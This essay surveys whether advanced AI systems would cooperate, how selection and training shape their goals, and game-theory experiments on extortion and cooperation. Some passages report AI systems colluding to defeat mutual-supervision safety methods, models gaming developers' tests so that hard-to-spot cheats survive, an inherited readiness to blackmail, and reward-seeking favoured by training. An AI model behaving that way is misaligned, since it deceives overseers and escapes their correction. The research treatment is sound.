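An agent without source code to inspect lacks even that guarantee. Suppose FairBot plays against a human farmer who would never steal. FairBot has no code to read, so it cannot prove that the farmer will cooperate, and it steals. More intelligence would change this only if it gave FairBot another way to prove what the farmer would do.

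Dafoe, who on balance favours making AI systems better at cooperating, says that cooperation can harm anyone it excludes. If AIs can deal with each other much faster and more reliably than they can deal with people, they may bypass humans in trade and decision-making. Some safety methods also rely on AI systems to supervise one another, and those would fail if the systems cooperated against the people they worked for.

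The merged successor of the paperclip-maker and the staple-maker would keep its commitments to both. But neither had any reason to ask it to protect people, who need steel for their cars and bridges.

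## Whether competition would keep shaping the goals of AI systems

Even if all existing AI systems resolved their conflicts by agreement, new systems with different goals might appear later, and the agreement would not bind them. For example, a system that only made copies of itself could outcompete both a system that makes paperclips and one that makes staples. Selection of this kind can change which goals are common even if no agent changes its own goals.

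### What selection needs

Natural selection acts on any population whose members differ, pass their differences on to their copies, and leave more or fewer copies because of those differences. Robots, which are not alive, have met these conditions and evolved to share food.

Suppose some AI systems have goal A and the rest have goal B. Every copy has the same goal as its parent, and the A systems grow 1% faster per cycle. If A starts with 1% of the population, the ratio of A to B is 1 to 99, and it rises by a factor of 1.01 each cycle. For A to reach 99%, the ratio has to become 99 to 1, which is 99 × 99 = 9,801 times what it was. The number of cycles this takes is

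ln 9,801 / ln 1.01 ≈ 924.

This would take about 23,000 years if a cycle is a human generation of 25 years, but two and a half years if the systems copy themselves once a day. The change would be easy to miss at first, since A would still have only about 7% of the population after 200 cycles.

If every system has the same goal, selection can't favor one goal over another. A also doesn't spread if the B systems can copy its way of growing. A system that wants staples can build factories and computers as fast as its rival and make the staples later, so the ratio stays at 1 to 99. Competition for growth therefore changes which goals are common only if some goals get in the way of growing.

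AI systems already inherit traits from one another, because developers often train a new model on answers written by an older "teacher" model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three "hereditary traits" in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a readiness to blackmail people in a highly contrived test. They traced both largely to the teacher. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed the two traits, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not. Developers can therefore pass on traits they never chose, and they can't yet tell which examples carry them.

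### Competition that wears values away

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the best-known statement of the fear that competition will destroy what people value. Alexander imagines a few rats arriving on an island with plenty of food and time to make art. Eventually the island fills up, and some of each generation starve. A sect that gives up art to spend more time looking for food loses slightly fewer of its members, and in the end no rat makes art, even though none had to decide that art is worthless. With a 1% advantage per generation, the sect can grow from 1% of the rats to 99% in 924 generations.

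Moloch, a name Alexander takes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, stands for whatever keeps people in arrangements that all of them hate. Another of the essay's examples is a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help to kill anyone who breaks either rule. By the folk theorem, such an arrangement can be an equilibrium. The citizens obey because the others would kill them if they disobeyed, so they could escape by all agreeing to stop at once. The rats' trap is different, because an agreement among the artistic rats would not save them unless it also bound the sect.

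Alexander thinks several things have slowed the loss of values so far. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept. A coffee-picking robot would remove the need to offer acceptable wages. Technology can also remove physical limits. Religious sects that want as many children as possible grow slowly because pregnancy takes nine months and children need years of care, whereas software can copy itself as fast as it can find hardware. Alexander's remedy is a "Gardener", a superintelligence that cares about human values and is powerful enough to stop anyone from competing in ways that destroy them.

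Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. But that would not be enough to stop the two farmers from stealing. If each added 5% of the neighbour's payoff to their own, a farmer with an honest neighbour would still value theft at 5 and honesty at only 3.15. A little unselfishness could be enough where the temptation is weaker, but under selection it will become rarer if it slows down those who have it.

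### A ruler with no rivals

Alexander's Gardener would be a singleton. Bostrom argued in 2004 that evolution might come to favour agents that had given up everything enjoyable, perhaps even consciousness, and that only a singleton could reliably prevent this. A singleton could be a dictator or a machine, but it could also be a democratic world government or a worldwide moral code with effective enforcement.

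Alexander compares the Gardener to a monarch, who has supposedly won every competition already. Some readers objected that real monarchs have to keep their generals and officials loyal or lose the throne. An AI might avoid this problem if it could staff its government with copies of itself.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined how long such a government could last. The goals of human institutions drift partly because members die and their successors want something else. Digital minds don't have to die, and computers can store a description of those minds' goals almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority.

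Suppose that between daily checks, each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, independently of the others. With nine copies, the majority is wrong only if at least five copies of the same bit flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸.

For a description a trillion bits long, the chance of a single uncorrected error in a million years is then about one in 20 million. The real risk would be higher because sabotage or a design fault could damage all the copies together, but ordinary copying errors would hardly matter.

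Even perfectly preserved text can be ambiguous when something unforeseen happens. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds as well as written rules, so that the institution could restart an original mind and ask what it would want. They conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless an alien civilisation interfered.

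Copying AI systems exactly prevents new goals from arising by accident, but it doesn't stop selection among the goals that already exist. It helps the systems that multiply fastest, because their descendants never lose that advantage through a copying error. Exact copying can therefore lock in goals only if one goal, or one enforceable agreement among systems with different goals, already prevails.

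The economist Robin Hanson thinks that a world without competition would also be dangerous because it would lack the only remedy known to work against decay in large systems. Firms, empires and large pieces of software tend to decay as they age, filling up with rules and special cases that suited older conditions. Each addition makes the next change harder. People rarely manage to reverse this, and usually a younger rival takes over instead. A singleton would have abolished the competition that makes such replacement possible.

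Finnveden and colleagues have a good answer to the decay caused by staff who retire, forget or put their careers first. Decay in software is harder to prevent, because a program can become useless when the world around it changes, even if every copy is perfect. A singleton might let parts of itself compete under rules it set, as large companies do with their divisions. It would then have to make sure that no winner became strong enough to ignore the rules.

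### Wild animals and farm animals

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems are already becoming subject to selection. Many versions exist, developers build new ones from old ones, and the more useful versions spread. He argued that companies and armed forces that give their AI agents more freedom will tend to beat those that check every decision. Hendrycks expects these pressures to favour selfish systems, meaning systems that promote their own survival and spread at the expense of humans, whether or not they intend to.

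Hendrycks also doubts that the mechanisms behind human cooperation would protect people. Reciprocity works only while humans have something worth giving in return. Kinship would not help either, since AI systems would resemble one another far more than they resembled humans.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection produces selfishness only under certain conditions. Natural selection favored wolves that could look after themselves, but people bred dogs for obedience and friendliness. AI development looks more like breeding, because developers decide which systems to copy and customers decide which ones to buy, and neither wants a system that fights its owners. Competition between companies might therefore produce very docile AI. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks, however, that systems that "go feral" and reproduce without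 human supervision could be a grave danger.

Breeding can be remarkably effective, but breeders select for what they can see. Suppose some models exploit flaws in the tests that developers use to choose between them. Developers copy these models 20% more often than honest ones, unless they notice the exploit, in which case they scrap the model. Let *d* again be the probability of spotting a cheat. The cheats' success relative to honest models is then

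1.2(1 − *d*),

which is below 1 when *d* is above 1/6. Developers who catch half the cheats will soon have hardly any. If they catch only a tenth, cheats spread 8% faster than honest models and go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 119 rounds. Even successful breeding has a side effect, because the cheats that survive are the ones that were hardest to spot, so *d* may fall over time.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem one level up, using a theoretical model in which selection acts on developers' training recipes. One heritable trait of a recipe is how strongly it exposes the language model to an extra set of tasks late in training. Stronger exposure does not necessarily make a recipe more successful. If the extra tasks fit badly with the later evaluation, the language model may learn to exploit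 the scoring or lose other abilities. It may also improve on a measurable substitute while getting worse at what developers wanted.

Developers can select for good character directly. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) improved a model's behaviour on several other alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, including better resistance to prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character. They got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their artificial training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve. These findings give some support to Boudry and Friederich, but they show only that developers can select for good behaviour on tests they know how to write.

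AI companies also compete with each other. A company that rejects every suspicious model may lose customers to one that doesn't, so selection can act on companies as well as models. Whether docile AI wins then depends on whether customers and regulators can distinguish it from harmful AI, and on whether the harm falls on the people paying for the AI. For example, customers will quickly reject an AI that steals from them but may keep using one that steals from other people.

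### Selection during training

Selection also happens within a single model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rewards the better attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make similar behaviour more likely. The attempts are like a population, and the fraction of attempts that show a trait is like the trait's frequency in that population.

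In the simplest mathematical version, a trait appears in a share *p* of attempts. Attempts with the trait earn an average reward of *R*₁, and those without it earn *R*₀. A small training step then changes *p* by an amount proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀).

Biologists use the same equation to describe how a gene spreads, with fitness in place of reward. According to the equation, a trait can spread without causing the reward if it tends to occur alongside whatever does.

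In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) explains that the framework measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Arguments about whether training encourages bad motives have mostly been qualitative. Developers who could identify the pressure behind a bad trait might remove it instead of suppressing the symptoms. The researchers tested the framework on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

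An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, makes the same prediction. A reward-seeking model works out what the scoring system rewards and does that, whereas another model might learn a separate trick for each kind of task. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, each of which strengthens whatever earned the reward by 2%, and reward-seeking starts out a million times weaker than each trick. In a single environment, both could gain from every update, so reward-seeking would still be a million times weaker at the end. With ten environments of 100 updates each, every trick gains from only 100 updates, while reward-seeking can gain from all 1,000 and ends up about 55 times as strong as any of the tricks. With two environments of 500 updates each, it would reach 2% of their strength.

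Traits that are useful across many environments can be benign. As a commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out, arithmetic is one example, and so are most of the reasoning skills that developers want. More varied training favors broad strategies, but whether it produces honest competence or an interest in the score depends on which earns more reward and how common each was at the start.

Training also differs from natural selection. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, proposes describing language models in terms of "cognitive patterns", computations within the AI that influence its actions. These patterns gain or lose influence through selection, but they do not have offspring. They also share the same machinery while they compete, unlike the separate organisms that evolution acts on.

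Training can also amplify traits that the reward ignores. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* gives the example of a model that could complete a coding task while feeling either happy or distressed, with the same reward for both. Suppose it initially succeeds while happy in 30% of attempts, succeeds while distressed in 10% and fails in 60%. Under the basic biological equation, happy and distressed successes would both grow while keeping their 3:1 ratio. When failures had fallen to 1%, about 74% of attempts would be happy successes and 25% distressed ones.

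A simple form of reinforcement learning gives a different result, because behaviour that is already common also gets larger adjustments. If *h*, *u* and *f* are the shares of happy successes, distressed successes and failures, the logarithm of *h*/*u* grows at a rate proportional to

(*h* − *u*)*f*.

By the time failures have fallen to 1%, about 95% of attempts are happy and 4% are distressed. If the model had started out mostly distressed, training would have made it almost always distressed. Developers who know exactly what they reward may therefore still be surprised by the dispositions that training produces. Those dispositions are inherited in the sense used in this dispute, and can remain after the training pressure has gone.

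### Would selection favour intelligence itself?

Some people think that selection would push all successful AI systems towards the same goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by a writer who goes by lumpenspace, argues that this goal would be intelligence itself. According to the essay, a brilliant paperclip-maker could exist, and intelligence does not lead to human morality, but the goal of making paperclips would not survive in a world where many agents improve themselves and compete. The essay argues that agents that care directly about becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open should beat those that want them only for the sake of paperclips.

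Bostrom treats self-preservation and the pursuit of resources as means to other goals. The idea that selection turns these means into ends comes from the philosopher Nick Land. On this view, greater intelligence is the most useful means because it improves all the others, so it should eventually become the highest end.

Lumpenspace mainly argues that simple-minded goals take a lot of effort to keep. "Paperclip" is a human idea about bent wire. An AI that discovered new physics would have to keep translating that idea into its new picture of the world. It would also have to resist changes to itself that would make it more competitive but less interested in paperclips. An agent that had to do neither could move faster.

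The outcome depends on the size of the burden. If it slowed growth by a steady 1%, the earlier calculation would apply, and paperclip-makers would become rare within about 924 cycles. But storing a definition of paperclips, and occasionally checking that it still makes sense, may take about the same resources in a small system as in an enormous one, so the share of resources used would shrink towards zero as the system grew. A paperclip-maker that postponed making paperclips could meanwhile do everything that a system that valued intelligence did, and would have as much reason to study physics.

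Another objection came from a commenter who noted that ants are enormously successful without much intelligence. Small programs that replicated easily and copied useful tricks from one another might likewise overwhelm a few brilliant competitors by being fast, numerous and varied. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That is a fair reply about ants, but the commenter's programs would evolve faster than ants do.

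Another critic complained that the essay attacks a claim nobody makes. The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds someone could build, and nobody denies that competition makes some goals more common than others. The essay does not refute Bostrom's own version of the thesis. Lumpenspace was targeting a stronger version, on which a paperclip-maker needs no special complications or inefficiencies, but the critic held that this version also concerns which minds could be built. A further objection was that the goal of "more intelligence" fits countless different futures. One mind might spend a galaxy on number theory and another on geometry, so the goal leaves most of what matters undecided.

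The essay calls lock-in "the real crux". An AI with a foolish goal needs to win only once if it can then prevent anyone else from competing. Lumpenspace replies that such an AI would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its own descendants. In the comments, lumpenspace points to the British Empire, which dominated its world, then stagnated and broke up into parts that kept competing.

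This shows that a singleton would need intelligence, but it could pursue intelligence in order to make paperclips. It would lose that goal only if it changed by accident or lost control to a part of itself with a different goal. The British Empire had foreign rivals and officials with interests of their own, but a singleton made of exact copies that corrected one another's errors would give selection far less variation to act on. Lumpenspace concedes that the essay's view would be much less comforting if a singleton locked in a thin goal before selection could act. The view would also be less plausible if agents devoted to intelligence regularly lost to agents with narrow goals in complex environments.

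### Can goodness compete?

If competition favours some goals over others, good goals could lose out. In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished several versions of this worry.

Carlsmith thinks biological humans will eventually be unable to compete as workers, because AI will do nearly every job better and more cheaply. That would not doom human values, because AI systems could work for them, much as a security guard's labour serves the values of the parents who pay for it. However, it may be harder to make an AI serve good values than to make it maximise something easy to measure, such as clicks, so developers who aim for good values may fall behind. Carlsmith asks whether goodness would still be at a disadvantage if this difficulty were solved.

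Carlsmith distinguishes races that hurt everyone from contests in which good values are inherently weaker, a distinction he thinks Alexander's essay blurs. In an arms race, both sides would usually prefer fewer weapons, so both have a reason to seek an agreement. He is fairly optimistic about these cases because better technology may make commitments more reliable. He worries more about opponents that would not want an agreement.

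The usual reason for optimism here is the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed in 2019. It holds, roughly, that agents with good values can copy the strategies their rivals use to gain resources and influence. An agent that wants people to flourish and one that wants paperclips could fight, trade and build in the same way, and differ only in how they eventually used their gains. If they began with 30% and 70% of the world's resources, they could expect to end with about the same shares. This matches the case in the growth example where agents can adopt the same growth policy whatever their goals.

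Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent he calls a "locust", which values only spreading and consuming as fast as possible. A paperclip-maker that reaches a new galaxy wants to keep some of it for paperclips, but a locust might burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent with good values could copy this policy only by destroying what it was trying to gain. It also couldn't negotiate a slower pace, because the locust values racing for its own sake.

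Less exotic agents could also have an advantage over good ones. Some would lie or steal when good agents refused to. Good agents might have to protect fragile humans, or want to think carefully before doing something irreversible. An agent that didn't care what its descendants valued could avoid spending resources on controlling them.

An audience member pointed out that bad agents may have scruples and weaknesses too. Carlsmith agreed that choosing the worst rival from all possible value systems is somewhat unfair, since nothing guarantees that locusts will ever exist. There is also no single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. But competition may steadily push agents toward becoming locusts, because an agent that starts to value growth for its own sake may grow a little faster than one that values it only as a means.

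Carlsmith isn't certain that a world of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and fight rivals, and intelligent agents that can reflect on themselves might all be conscious. They might also be more varied than a world of nothing but paperclips. He still thinks the chance that such a world would be very bad is serious enough that nobody should simply let it happen.

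Preventing competition from shaping the goals of AI systems would mean stopping anyone from creating locusts, or stopping locusts from becoming powerful. This might require limits on reproduction, weapons and space travel, enforced by something close to a singleton. Carlsmith compares this control to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. The people in charge might be incompetent or tyrannical, and they might suppress harmless newcomers along with dangerous ones. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of such control, at least over locust-like values.

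### Whether defence beats attack in space

How much control is necessary depends partly on whether defence beats attack in space. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that it does, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. Stars are so far apart that attacking is slow and takes a lot of resources. Whoever reached a star system first might be able to hold it with a small fraction of its resources unless an attacker used far more.

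Others were less sure. The most efficient structures in space might be huge and unable to dodge, which would make them easy targets. A defender would then have to build less efficient ones, even if nobody ever attacked. Carlsmith said he often meets people who are confident about this question, and that their confidence surprises him.

Strong defences would also protect locusts that arrived first, and on a long journey even a small advantage in speed would give them plenty of time to build those defences. The speed of light limits how much faster they could travel by burning everything for fuel. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy and adds less than 1% to the speed, but over a billion light years, the faster locust would arrive about nine million years before a more frugal rival that left at the same time.

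Some commenters also worried about vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a small region of space falls into a lower-energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. The commenter who favoured defence thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that advanced agents could trigger it. Vacuum decay would give an attacker no territory, so it doesn't contradict the claim that territory is easy to hold. But an agent with very few resources could use it to destroy everyone else's, and preventing that might require policing everywhere such agents could live.

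## Simulated contests between cleverer and simpler players

Researchers can test some of these arguments by having simple and sophisticated computer programs play the same game against one another thousands of times. Most use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, usually with the two farmers' payoffs: 3 each if both are honest, 1 each if both steal, and 5 for the thief and 0 for the other if only one steals.

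### From tit for tat to trained programs

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to enter programs in a tournament. The fourteen entries and a program that moved at random all played each other. *Overview of strategies*, part of the documentation for the free Axelrod software library, lists Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat in first place. It was the simplest entry. According to Axelrod's account on the University of Michigan's *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*, it won again in a later tournament with 62 entries.

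Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it steals only in reply to a theft. It won on total points by settling into long runs of cooperation with most of the programs it met. Programs that tried an occasional unprovoked theft often started feuds that lost them more points than the thefts had gained. One lesson Axelrod drew was that players should not be too clever.

However, tit for tat copes badly with mistakes. If two farmers both use it and one steals by accident, the other steals back the next night, the first retaliates the night after, and they go on taking turns. Later mistakes may end the feud or make it worse. However rare the mistakes are, in the long run each farmer averages only 2.25, the same as if both decided by tossing coins. A more forgiving version, in which each farmer lets a third of thefts pass, does much better because a mistake leads to only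 two retaliations on average.

Clever programs did better in later tournaments. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. They had trained some of the programs, including lookup tables and small neural networks, by trial and error, keeping the variants that scored highest. Trained programs took the top 11 places. The best ones never stole first, cooperated with strong opponents, and exploited weak opponents that tried to steal from them.

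They did not beat many of their opponents, though. The top scorer won about 48 of its 175 matches. A program that always steals won about 162 but did not make the top 15 on points. A clever program built to score highly therefore behaves very differently from one built to finish ahead of each rival.

The trained programs also had an advantage because they had practised against many of the strategies they later faced. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) made the test harder by drawing about 11,400 random line-ups from 195 strategies. Each line-up played four kinds of tournament, with and without mistakes, and with matches of fixed or uncertain length. Trained programs still did well, and the paper concluded that cleverness is not a handicap after all. But no program did well in every kind of tournament. Mistakes favoured generous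 programs, and short matches favoured those that were quick to retaliate. Using more of the match's history helped only slightly, with a correlation of about 0.1 between memory and score.

### How to extort a player that only adapts

Tournament programs differ in many ways at once. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) isolates a single difference in understanding. Suppose farmer A knows how the two scores depend on each other, while farmer B just changes its behaviour to raise its own score. Press and Dyson proved that A can enforce an unfair split of the gains from cooperation, and their simulations suggest that B will learn to accept it.

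Let *x* be A's average payoff over a very long game and *y* be B's. Both get 1 if they always steal, so *x* − 1 and *y* − 1 are their surpluses from cooperation. A can choose an extortion factor *k* greater than 1 and guarantee that

*x* − 1 = *k*(*y* − 1),

whatever B does. To enforce a factor of 3, A needs to remember only what happened last night and follow the probabilities in the second column of this table.

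| Last night | Chance that A is honest tonight | Change from A's last move, in 26ths | A's surplus last night minus 3 times B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both were honest | 11/13 | −4 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| A was honest, B stole | 1/2 | −13 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| A stole, B was honest | 7/26 | +7 | 4 + 3 = +7 |
| Both stole | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In the third column, an honest night counts as 26 and a theft as 0. After a night when both were honest, for example, A's chance of honesty drops from 26/26 to 22/26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because A can't keep becoming more honest, or less honest, forever. The last column contains the same numbers, so it must also average zero, which means A's average surplus is three times B's, however B plays.

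If B is always honest, the share of nights *h* on which A is honest settles where

*h* = (11/13)*h* + (7/26)(1 − *h*),

which gives *h* = 7/11. B gets 3 on those nights and nothing on the others, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. A gets 3 on the honest nights and 5 on the rest, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Two honest farmers would have had 3 each.

B can raise its own score only by cooperating more, which raises A's score three times as fast. The most B can get is 1.91, by always cooperating, while both players end up with 1 if B always steals. Press and Dyson simulated a B that took small steps towards a higher score while A used an extortion factor of 5. In every run they tried, B ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 to A's 3.94. A can't raise the factor without limit, because B's reward for cooperating shrinks towards nothing as the factor rises.

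A longer memory would not help B, because against an opponent that remembers only the last round, any strategy that uses more history scores the same as some strategy that uses only that round.

### Refusing to pay

If B realises that A might change course, it can steal every night until A offers better terms. This lowers B's payoff by about 0.91 a night and A's by about 2.73. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other player rejects the proposal.

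Refusal works only if A is paying attention, because B gains nothing by resisting once A has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it. A's advantage then comes from commitment, as it did for the driver who threw away the steering wheel. Finding the four probabilities took some mathematics, but anyone with dice can follow them. A very simple machine could therefore extort a superintelligence that cared only about its own score and knew the machine would never change.

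Two players who understand the game can cooperate. Each can choose a strategy that sets the other's average score anywhere from 1 to 3, although neither can set its own. If each sets the other's score at 3, neither can gain by stealing.

Two committed extortioners do much worse. If both use a factor of 3, A's surplus must be three times B's and B's must be three times A's. That is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each gets 1, the same as if they had always stolen from each other.

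### Extortion in a population

Press and Dyson's result attracted a lot of publicity, and the mathematician Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, complained that it had been hyped and misinterpreted. The "evolutionary opponent" in the title of Press and Dyson's paper is a single player that adapts, whereas in an evolving population a successful strategy spreads and increasingly meets copies of itself.

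This stops extortioners from taking over even a population of farmers who are always honest. Suppose a share *e* of the population consists of extortioners with a factor of 3, and everyone meets at random. An extortioner averages *e* + 3.73(1 − *e*), and an honest farmer averages 1.91*e* + 3(1 − *e*). These are equal when *e* is 4/9. Above that share, extortioners meet each other so often that they average less than the farmers they exploit. An extortioner ends up with 1 against a tit for tat player, while tit for tat players get 3 from one another.

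Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, simulated this kind of competition in populations of 1,024. They used a coercive strategy, closely related to extortion, that holds any opponent's average payoff to 2. Its rival, Pavlov, repeats its move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The coercive strategy beat Pavlov in every direct contest, by about 2.45 to 2. But Pavlov players scored 3 against each other, while coercive players scored only 2 against each other, so Pavlov drove them to extinction. When the strategies were allowed to mutate, coercive populations evolved into more cooperative ones.

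Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that selection favours generosity, which is almost the reverse of extortion. A generous player, as they define it, rewards cooperation fully, punishes defection only mildly, and loses more than its opponent if cooperation breaks down. Stewart and Plotkin started 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players each with extortionate strategies, and on average the populations evolved towards generous ones. When they allowed every strategy that remembers one round, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

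A player can be too generous. In a population of 100, another strategy can displace a player that accepts a loss more than about twice its opponent's.

These results would be reassuring if advanced AI systems met the same conditions, but they might differ in at least three ways. One is the number of players. Generous players do well in large populations because they gain so much from meeting one another. When there are only two players and the higher scorer replaces the other, Stewart and Plotkin's condition for surviving reduces to never scoring less than the rival, which extortioners meet and generous players don't. A race between two AI systems in which the loser disappears would be more like this two-player case than like a large population.

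*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion does much better when the players come from separate populations, and suggests that a host species could use it to enslave the organisms living inside it. Extortioners do badly against each other, but in this setting they meet only their victims. That weakness would therefore not protect humans if AI systems dealt with humans in one way and with each other in another.

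Extortioners that can recognise one another could achieve the same thing within a single population. Adami and Hintze gave their coercive players a tag and had them cooperate with anyone who carried it. If the tagged players started with more than 20% of the population, they took over from players who always defect. Adami and Hintze expect such an advantage to be short-lived, because others would evolve ways to counter it, such as copying the tag. But AI systems that could inspect one another's code might have tags that are much harder to fake.

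Something similar can evolve without anyone designing it. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (2018), Knight, Harper and colleagues compared 164 strategies in evolving populations and trained new ones to do well there. Some of the new strategies developed a "handshake", a pattern of moves by which copies recognise each other, and used it to resist invaders. Strategies with long memories and sophisticated behaviour also did well.

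### When players learn as they go

The programs in these contests choose only between two moves, so they never have to learn how to carry out a theft or an act of cooperation. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied neural networks that had to learn this by trial and error in two simple video games. They compared smaller networks with larger ones, treating size as a rough measure of mental capacity.

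In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. A player hit twice leaves the game for a while, and the other can take all the apples. Larger networks fired more often. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt the same prey, and both get a reward if they are close together when one of them catches it. Here larger networks cooperated more.

Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behaviour was harder to learn. In Gathering, a player can pick apples while almost ignoring the other player, but has to aim to hit that player. In Wolfpack, only hunting together takes coordination. Greater capacity made the harder behaviour easier to learn, whether cooperative or hostile. Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so someone looking only at the payoffs would not have predicted the difference.

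More patient networks were more hostile in Gathering and hunted alone more often in Wolfpack, whereas patience helped keep the two farmers honest. The networks treated each other as part of the environment and did not reason about how the other would respond. In Gathering, patience mainly led them to spend time removing a rival to get more apples later.

These networks are tiny and old by current standards. Results from language models are also mixed. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that stronger reasoners cooperate less in such dilemmas, while *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found no relation between capability and cooperation across eight models.

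Learning agents that can work out what kind of opponent they face may move from extortion to cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies chosen at random. The agents had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from its moves and adapt during the game. They ended up cooperating with each other.

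The researchers then studied the steps of this process separately. An agent that had practised only against fixed strategies quickly learned to make the best reply to each one. This made it easy to exploit, and a second agent trained against it learned to extort it, much as A extorted B. When two of these extorting agents played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened the effect. Press and Dyson's two extortioners were stuck with 1 each because neither could change its strategy, whereas these agents could still adapt in response to each other's pressure.

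When Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start what kind of opponent they faced, the agents no longer had to learn to adapt during the game, and they ended up defecting against each other. The same thing happened when the agents trained only against another learner. They developed the ability to adapt in only one of the three training environments, and there it led to cooperation.

It is unclear whether much more capable agents would behave the same way. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues treated as a good approximation of an endless game because their networks were small. An agent that could count the rounds and reason backwards from the last one might defect from the start.

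### What the programmer decides in advance

Even a very realistic simulation gives its players only the moves that somebody has programmed. The players in Harper and colleagues' tournaments could not identify or inspect their opponents, watch other matches, or know how many rounds were left. These rules prevented players from building reputations or reading each other's code, which might matter a great deal among superintelligences. Small exceptions to such rules can change the results. Two programs in Glynatsi and colleagues' study knew the length of each match and defected in the last two rounds, and both finished in the top 15 of the ordinary tournaments.

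The programmer also decides what makes one player superior. For example, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) gives some learning agents a wider beam for zapping others, or a larger reward for each item they collect. Those are reasonable ways to study inequality, but a superintelligence's main advantage might be a move that no one had thought to include in the simulation.

The payoffs matter just as much. B can put pressure on A, the extortioner, because A gets only 1 when both steal. If A were strong enough to get 4 a night even then, it would do better by stealing openly than by extorting B, and B's refusal to cooperate would no longer be a threat. Similarly, victims in Gathering can retaliate only because a hit never removes them for good. A simulation can show how clever players behave under given payoffs and rules, but it can't show whether a superintelligence would face rivals who could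 still hurt it.

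## Experiments on whether smarter players cooperate more

The programmer sets the goals of programs in a simulated contest, but people and language models come to a game with habits already formed. Experiments on them can therefore test whether players who reason better follow the incentives more closely, and whether this makes them more or less cooperative.

### People sorted by intelligence

*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) reports the most careful test with people, conducted at the University of Warwick. Students took an intelligence test and returned two days later to play repeated games for money. The researchers put high scorers in some sessions and low scorers in others, without telling anyone why. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, and when a match ended everyone changed partners.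 In total, 792 students took part, including some in sessions that mixed high and low scorers or were sorted by personality.

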